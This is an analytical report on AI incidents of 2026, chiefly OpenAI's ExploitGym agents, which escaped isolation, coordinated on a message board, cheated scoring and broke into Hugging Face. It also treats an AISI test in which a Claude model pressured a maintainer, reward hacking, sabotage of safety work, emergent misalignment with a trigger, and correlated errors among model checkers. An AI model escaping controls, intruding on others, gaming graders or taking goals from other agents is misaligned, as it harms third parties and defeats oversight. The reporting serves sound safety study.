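OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because of errors in the tasks, some of the weaknesses cannot be used this way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the test's designers that this is true of roughly 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or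 22 percent. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI scored the tasks without checking whether an agent had used the specified weakness, so a model could pass some of the flawed tasks by another route.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which could run for days. It ran them without some of the safeguards its public products have, to measure the models' full capabilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions by exploiting weaknesses in the surrounding software.

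On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

Within hours the agents had worked out the answers by cheating, and under OpenAI's actual scoring they could have handed these in for full marks. But some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a further check on how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version did not include that check, but agents said on the message board that it did. Others treated this as settled, and hundreds of them then worked for days on ways to get past the nonexistent check. Like the false claims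 that Xie and colleagues presented as company policy, this one had an authoritative source. Agents also could not easily test it without handing in their own answers.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. The next day agents found a way into the company's production systems. METR tracked 533 agents on the board in this period, and the share of them taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent after one agent confirmed that it could read files on those systems. About 700 agents took part in all. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

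The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online as a main cause of the incident, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many of the agents had already judged their tasks impossible and so had little use for a solution, which favours METR's account.

The agents passed on goals as well as facts. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent noted that its task did not cover harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and others argued against particular tactics. The refusals did little to slow the group because the remaining agents could use whatever anyone had already posted.

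These figures suggest a reproduction number well above 1, but they aren't enough to calculate it. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so the message board would have grown even if each agent had attracted fewer others.

### What stopped the agents

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators were gone. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI-assisted monitoring with catching the intrusion. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events from the intrusion. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack when it was ended by Hugging Face's defences and what looks like luck.

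OpenAI discovered its part in the attack through another incident on its own systems. From 13 July, agents were again working their way into its research network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control over part of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. In a separate test run that day, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI treats the activity on its own systems as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Even so, the leftover material was an unusual latent flaw, because one group of agents created it and another triggered it.

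A security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI shut down the tests and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It did not find and shut down the last running version of the model family until 29 July.

The agents had been passing notes since May, during training, and there were several earlier chances to recognise the problem.

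| Event in 2026 | Date | Days until OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file | 12 May | 69 |
| An OpenAI team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access | about 26 May | about 55 |
| A security alert leads staff to the message board, and they let the test continue | 27 June | 23 |
| Heavy activity by agents causes an outage | 4 July | 16 |
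| Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 9 |
| Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | 16 July | 4 |

After the outage, OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that response did not know about the board or grasp its importance. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board within about a day. The repair had removed the messages but left the impossible tasks, the model and the shared service in place.

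OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing about the incident, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well the system would catch an unfamiliar problem.

METR's investigation has limits too. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings. The agreed scope left out the training in May and the events of 19 July, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of those periods.

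### Accident, disposition or negligence

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory to the incident and compares it with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student wrote to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made the worm spread much faster than its author intended, and it disabled about 6,000 machines. The damage led to the first computer emergency response team. The think tank argues that society should likewise expect accidents with AI agents, learn from them and build institutions that can respond.

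Much about the incident fits Perrow's description. Agents used a service for installing software as a message board, a mistake in a test kept them searching, and a published paper misled them about the scoring. Few engineers would have predicted that combination. The incident fits Perrow's idea of tight coupling less well. Once the agents could run commands at Hugging Face, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of its servers in under 13 hours, which left people little time to react. But the agents had used message boards for eight weeks before that, so OpenAI had plenty of time to step in. Perrow also excluded accidents caused by large, avoidable mistakes, so the decision on 27 June to let the test continue counts against calling this a normal accident.

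OpenAI puts more emphasis on the models' dispositions, meaning how they tend to act in certain kinds of situations. It names four: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that look impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Part of its evidence comes from a training run that contributed to the main model. Over that run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and some were rewarded for results they got this way. OpenAI also suspects that training the models to work in teams led to the note-passing. METR did not examine the training, so nobody outside the company has confirmed this part of the explanation.

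*Agent Meltdowns* gives some independent support to the view that the behaviour comes from the agents' own dispositions. Its agents came from several companies and had no message board, but they still took unsafe steps when an ordinary task became impossible. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one experimental model, though the agents in that study did nothing on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

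How an agent tends to behave depends on its surroundings as well as on its model. OpenAI found in later tests that adding ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. Among tens of thousands of agents, that reduction might still leave a few attempts, and the message board in July began with one agent's post.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company in August, according to Axios. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security firm IANS, makes no legal claim but stresses the gaps in monitoring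 and governance that led the company to miss warning signs.

The strongest evidence of negligence is what OpenAI knew. One of its teams had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in May, and its security staff traced an alert to the board in June. The company already had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI can argue that the agents used previously unknown weaknesses and that no single person knew all the facts. The unknown weaknesses explain how the agents got out, but not why the tests continued after earlier agents had escaped.

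It is harder to judge whether OpenAI could have foreseen an attack on another company. OpenAI's technical report describes agents using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May, during unrelated research. If staff knew about this at the time, the July attack went only somewhat further than what they had already seen. OpenAI does not report that they knew, and an outside reader cannot establish whether they did, though a court could.

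Evidence for one of these readings can also support another. If the models visibly tended to cheat and pass notes, the dispositional reading is right, but the incident also becomes easier to foresee and so harder to excuse. The normal-accident reading is the weakest explanation of this attack, given how many warnings came first. It is more useful as a prediction, because a company that fixes every fault on OpenAI's list could still encounter a combination that nobody has listed.

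Responsibility will be harder to assign when the agents belong to different companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. In this incident one company ran all the attacking agents and could switch them off once it understood what they were doing.

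### A test that reached a real software project

Other organisations besides OpenAI also had incidents during testing that summer. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

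That makes it a near miss, whereas Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, while the Institute's test ran with internet access and without the model's safeguards against hacking, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model in the Institute's test was also trying to persuade a human maintainer, who could refuse or take time to check. At Hugging Face, the agents needed nobody's agreement once they could run commands.

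The Institute later replayed its scenario, which gives better evidence about the model's dispositions than a single incident can. In some replays, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, so confusion about whether the target was real does not explain the behaviour. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often described the attack as harmful. A model that answers an ethical question correctly may still act against that answer during a task. Some of OpenAI's agents likewise wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on.

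Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they wrote more often that they were being tested. We cannot tell from the lower attack rate alone whether they became safer or became better at detecting tests.

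## How one flaw fails in many places at once

In the cascades described so far, problems spread from one part to another, as extra load on a server or a false message between agents. Parts can also fail together because of a shared cause, even when nothing passes between them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Two backup pumps may both stop when the cable that powers them fails, and two AI models may both misread a price because they learned from the same faulty examples.

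### Two checkers with a shared cause

Suppose the refund shop has two models check every refund, and each misjudges one refund in 100. If their errors are independent, both misjudge the same refund one time in 10,000. Reliability engineers have a simple correction for shared causes, the beta-factor model. Let p be the chance that each checker fails, and b the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both. The shared causes make both fail with probability bp. Each checker also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − b)p, and both do so at once with probability ((1 − b)p)². The chance that both fail is therefore about

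bp + ((1 − b)p)²

With p at 0.01 and 10,000 refunds a day, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | Chance that both checkers fail | Refunds a day that both misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

When b is 0.1, shared causes produce a tenth of each checker's failures but more than 90 percent of the cases where both fail. Adding a third checker with the same weakness would lower the number of refunds that every checker misjudges only from 11 a day to 10. If all three were independent, they would all misjudge the same refund about once in 100 days.

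### How often models make the same mistake

Nobody can work out b for two language models from their designs, so researchers measure how often the models' errors coincide. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions by being right. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs picked the same wrong answer on average 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picking.

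Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models can be expected to agree on errors more often than if they picked wrong answers at random. But agreement was higher among models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A customer who bought both for a second opinion would have caught almost none of these shared errors by comparing their answers.

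*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these nine judges, the result is about 2.2. Adding more similarly correlated judges could not raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

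All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible. But human annotators disagree in more varied ways, and the corresponding figure for them was 5.8 votes.

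Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2 percent). A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3 percent. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. Still, when every model is wrong, neither a vote among them nor software that picks the best model for each question can produce the right answer.

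Often, at least one model answers correctly but is outvoted. For 98.4 percent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

Algorithmic monoculture is when many organisations depend on the same model or on similar ones. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every employer ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. A high figure does not by itself show error, since 20 perfect judges would all choose the same quarter and turn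 away the other 75 percent. But when models rank applicants similarly, an applicant whom one model underrates has less chance of getting an interview elsewhere.

### What a second model's approval is worth

Developers now routinely have one model check another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple version, in which two models separately judge whether the same claims are true. The dangerous case is a false claim that both accept, because their agreement raises no alarm. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

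p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When the two error rates are equal and small, ρ has almost the same effect as b in the beta-factor model. With both rates at 0.01 and ρ at 0.1, the probability of both errors occurring together is again about 0.0011.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of claims. They read the models' judgments from their written answers and, using simple classifiers called probes, from their internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But mixing families only reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another kind of probe that share rose slightly. The checker's accuracy mattered more than whether it came from another company.

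Those tests were hard, and shared errors matter most in the systems that look most reliable, where errors are rare. If two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.26 between their errors makes them fail together about twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. If each is wrong 1 percent of the time, the same correlation makes them fail together about 27 times as often.

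A second model can still be worth having. In the 1 percent case, one model alone would fail on 100 refunds in 10,000, and both would fail on about 27, so the second would catch nearly three quarters of the first one's errors. An operator who assumed the models' errors were independent would expect it to catch 99 percent. The correlation for rare errors on easy tasks could be quite different from 0.26, so an operator would have to measure it on the actual task.

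Shared errors also distort the scores that models give each other. A judge that gets a question wrong marks the same mistake as right and can't give credit for the right answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 percent. But on a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51. All nine judges in the study favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

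Operators can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to check which of their agents share an underlying model, training data or instructions, and to consider diversifying them. The advice is sensible, but it would not have helped the refund shop, where both models relied on the same misread price. A few lines of ordinary software comparing each refund with the original order would have been a more independent check than any second model.

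### One change that reaches every user

Copies of a model share all its flaws, so even a small mistake in training can affect everyone who uses it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2019 accident at OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to write text that people rated highly. While tidying up their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to seek low ratings. A reversed reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, so the model went on writing fluently.

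The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, but the model soon wrote nothing else. The more faithfully the raters followed the instructions, the more clearly they steered the model towards the text they rated lowest. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. The flaw was extreme, but it lasted about a night and the model had no users yet.

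The same project also produced a fault that was harder to notice than the reversed reward, whose output was obviously wrong. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the people rating summaries preferred sentences copied straight from the original text, so the models learned to copy. A copied summary is accurate and looks fine.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was closer to this second kind of fault. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, and the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened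 the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update in a comparison with the old version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

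The training and the user trial shared a weakness. The new reward came partly from users' thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do well in the trial. This made the trial a second checker with a high b, and the experts' impressions were more independent evidence.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Releasing the new version to gradually larger groups might have exposed fewer people, but only if the checks between groups had measured something other than approval.

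### Flaws that pass through training data

Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, and a flaw can pass to the new model along with the useful material. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent. The company eventually traced the increase to a reward meant to give the model a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. The reward tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin".

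The habit also grew in responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI says that training spread the habit beyond the setting where it was rewarded, and that some of the resulting text then became training data, which strengthened it further. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. OpenAI found many examples containing the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in the training data.

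A search for "goblin" can find that kind of flaw, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on numbers from a teacher without that instruction.

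The students tended to pick up their teachers' preferences, and the effect was larger for politicians than for animals. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, a student based on the Chinese model Qwen named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the comparison student. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of number sequence did little better than guessing, so a developer could easily have approved the data. But students became less likely to name some animals, such as dogs and tigers, and the European model Ministral showed almost no effect.

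Researchers disagreed during 2026 about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead. It also depended heavily on the instructions at the top of the conversation. One student trained under ChatGPT's standard instructions named the wolf in 98 percent of answers under those instructions and in about 1 percent under Qwen's. That fragility would limit accidental transfer but also make a transferred trait harder to find, because a test under the wrong instructions would miss it.

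*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the claim about LoRA was too strong. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA addition named the cat 87 percent of the time, while a student given full training did so only 3 percent of the time. But full training also transferred the preference with far more data. Penalties that keep a student close to the original model made the transfer stronger, though one might expect them to block it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found transfer with full training, in a small model.

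Whether teacher and student start from the same model matters more. Tang and colleagues counted a run as a success if the student favoured the animal more than every comparison student did. When both came from the same small Pythia model, 97 percent of runs succeeded, and the typical successful student was 35 percentage points more likely to name the animal. When they came from two different model families, 14 percent succeeded, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and this shift leaves traces in the numbers that mostly affect only models with the same internal layout.

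Abilities, as well as preferences, can pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered unrelated everyday requests, and a student from the same base model was trained on those answers. In one version of the experiment, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8 percent. A student from a different company's model gained almost nothing, although it could learn the task when taught it directly.

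In these experiments, researchers planted the traits on purpose, and most of the traits were harmless, so the results do not show how often serious flaws pass between models by accident. They do suggest looking at companies that train each model on the output of a closely related one, because transfer is strongest under those conditions. Checking the training data for offensive or false statements might not reveal the transfer.

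### Repairing every copy at once

A shared model also has an advantage, because its owner can repair it for everyone at once. Suppose 100 shops each have a 1 percent chance this month of a serious flaw in their refund model. If they all use separate models, one shop will have a flaw on average. If they share a model, the average is still one, but there is a 99 percent chance that no shop has the flaw and a 1 percent chance that all 100 do. Suppose also that the owner of the shared model would need one day to find and repair the flaw, while each separate shop would need 30 days. Sharing then cuts the expected time that shops spend with a flawed model from 30 shop-days to one.

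The GPT-4o rollback supports this argument. Hundreds of millions of people could notice the change, and OpenAI could restore the old version for all of them in a day. If separate companies had been running their own altered copies, each would have had to find and fix the problem itself.

The advantage disappears if simultaneous failures do much more harm than the same number of failures spread over time. Customers can go elsewhere when one shop stops paying refunds, but not when they all stop. A shared repair also depends on someone noticing the flaw, and one that is hard to notice, such as the refund shop's comma, could remain in every copy for months. The owner then needs an earlier version without the flaw to go back to. OpenAI had one in April 2025, whereas Microsoft's engineers had to write their repair while Outlook was down.

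The owner also can't reach every copy. If other companies have downloaded the model or trained their own models on its output, they have to make the repair themselves. Even within one company, a flaw can pass to the next model before anyone finds its cause. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins.

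## Why AI systems change suddenly

OpenAI could trace the goblins in GPT-5.5 back through earlier models, but other changes have no such history. A new model may do something that no earlier model could, or behave badly in ways its developers never intended.

Such a surprise can have four causes. The model may have crossed a real threshold in what it has learned. It may have improved gradually while its test score stayed near zero. It may have had the ability for months before anyone found the instructions or tools that bring it out. Or people may have forecast badly. Several of these causes often act together, but they give different amounts of warning. A better score can show gradual progress that a crude one misses, whereas there may be no sign of a real threshold before a model crosses it.

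### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose the refund shop has an AI agent close its monthly accounts. The job has 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the result wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
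| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

When an agent's accuracy on each step rises from 90 to 99 percent, it gets only a tenth more steps right, but its chance of completing a 20-step job without a mistake rises almost sevenfold, from about one in eight to four in five. An agent can improve this much without getting better at any single attempt. If an agent with 90 percent accuracy notices each mistake and retries the step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens one time in 100. An update that only taught the agent to check its work could therefore produce the whole jump.

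The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a similar pattern in April 2026, when it tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. The steps were not equally hard, and with so few attempts the difference between none and three may be partly luck. Even so, Mythos Preview completed only about a third more steps on average, yet it could finish an attack that Opus 4.6 never did.

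Complete takeovers are the right measure for a network's owner, since a half-finished attack may do little harm. The number of steps completed is more useful for forecasting, because it starts to rise earlier.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Since 2022, researchers have argued about how many abilities only seem sudden because of the way they are scored. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at about 10²³ operations.

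In their reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only when the model rates the correct option highest. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden rise became gradual. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring method. Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that scoring could make gains look sudden, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real thresholds never occur.

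AI systems clearly learn some skills abruptly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half the answers in a table of clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a maximum. The network reproduced those answers almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps but could not work out the missing ones. It took nearly a million steps to get almost all the missing answers right. A large language model learns many skills at different times, so its average performance can improve smoothly even if some skills arrive abruptly.

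In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found thresholds in language models as well. They compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on tests. On several tests, including school mathematics, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. This happened even with scoring that gave partial credit, so the scoring method cannot be the whole explanation. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their models and data.

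Chance can also make a skill seem to appear suddenly. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models repeatedly with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data. On some tasks, most runs either learned the skill or failed to, with few in between. As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs changed smoothly. Suppose it rises from 10 percent at one size to 60 percent at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size will quite likely see a failure followed by a success, and may conclude that the skill requires the larger size. Training a frontier model costs so much that developers rarely repeat a run to check.

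Researchers can sometimes predict when an ability will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability to do it appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. From the size of this shift, they could predict when the ability would appear without the extra training, in models trained with up to four times as much computation. A company that quadruples its computation every year would therefore get up to a year's warning, but only of abilities it knew to look for.

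### Abilities that nobody had brought out

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems greatly improved a version of GPT-3's answers. On one set of problems, its accuracy rose from 17.7 percent to 78.7 percent without any new training. Even careful earlier tests would have badly underestimated the model's ability if they had not included a prompt like this.

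Smaller choices, such as which software runs a test, matter too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as how long a human expert needs for tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. When METR moved its tests to different software, GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the same tasks with the old software.

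The amount spent on running a model also affects the result. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) in each attempt at the simulated attack, and the model was still making progress at that limit. A failed test therefore shows only that a model did not succeed with those tools, instructions and budget. An attacker who can pay for more tokens might get further with the same model.

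### Narrow training with broad effects

Behaviour can change as unexpectedly as ability. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary help with code and received code with a security flaw, without any warning. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

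In the comparison groups, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. One plausible explanation is that the model learned something general about the character of an assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

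In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a certain marker appeared in the user's message. The resulting model gave bad answers to the selected questions about half the time when the marker was present, and less than 0.1 percent of the time when it was absent. A tester who did not know the marker would almost certainly have missed this latent flaw.

The 20 percent figure exaggerates how bad the model was in general, because the rate was about 6 percent on a wider set of questions fixed in advance. The change can also be easy to undo. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. But developers can use this fix only if they have noticed the problem.

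The Betley experiment used deliberately bad training data, which a careful company would avoid. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used something closer to normal practice. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that it could pass by cheating. The model's scores for other kinds of bad behaviour rose sharply at the same time as it learned to cheat. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the rise in other bad behaviour, although the model still cheated.

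This shows that a small fault in how a company grades programming exercises can affect behaviour well outside programming. It is relevant to the agents that attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had rewarded some agents for results they got by cheating, but it does not establish that the rewards caused the attack.

### Fast trends and real jumps in 2026

A capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that is larger or earlier than the previous trend suggested, so fast progress alone does not qualify. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At this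 rate, someone who tries AI once a year will be surprised each time, even if the trend stays the same.

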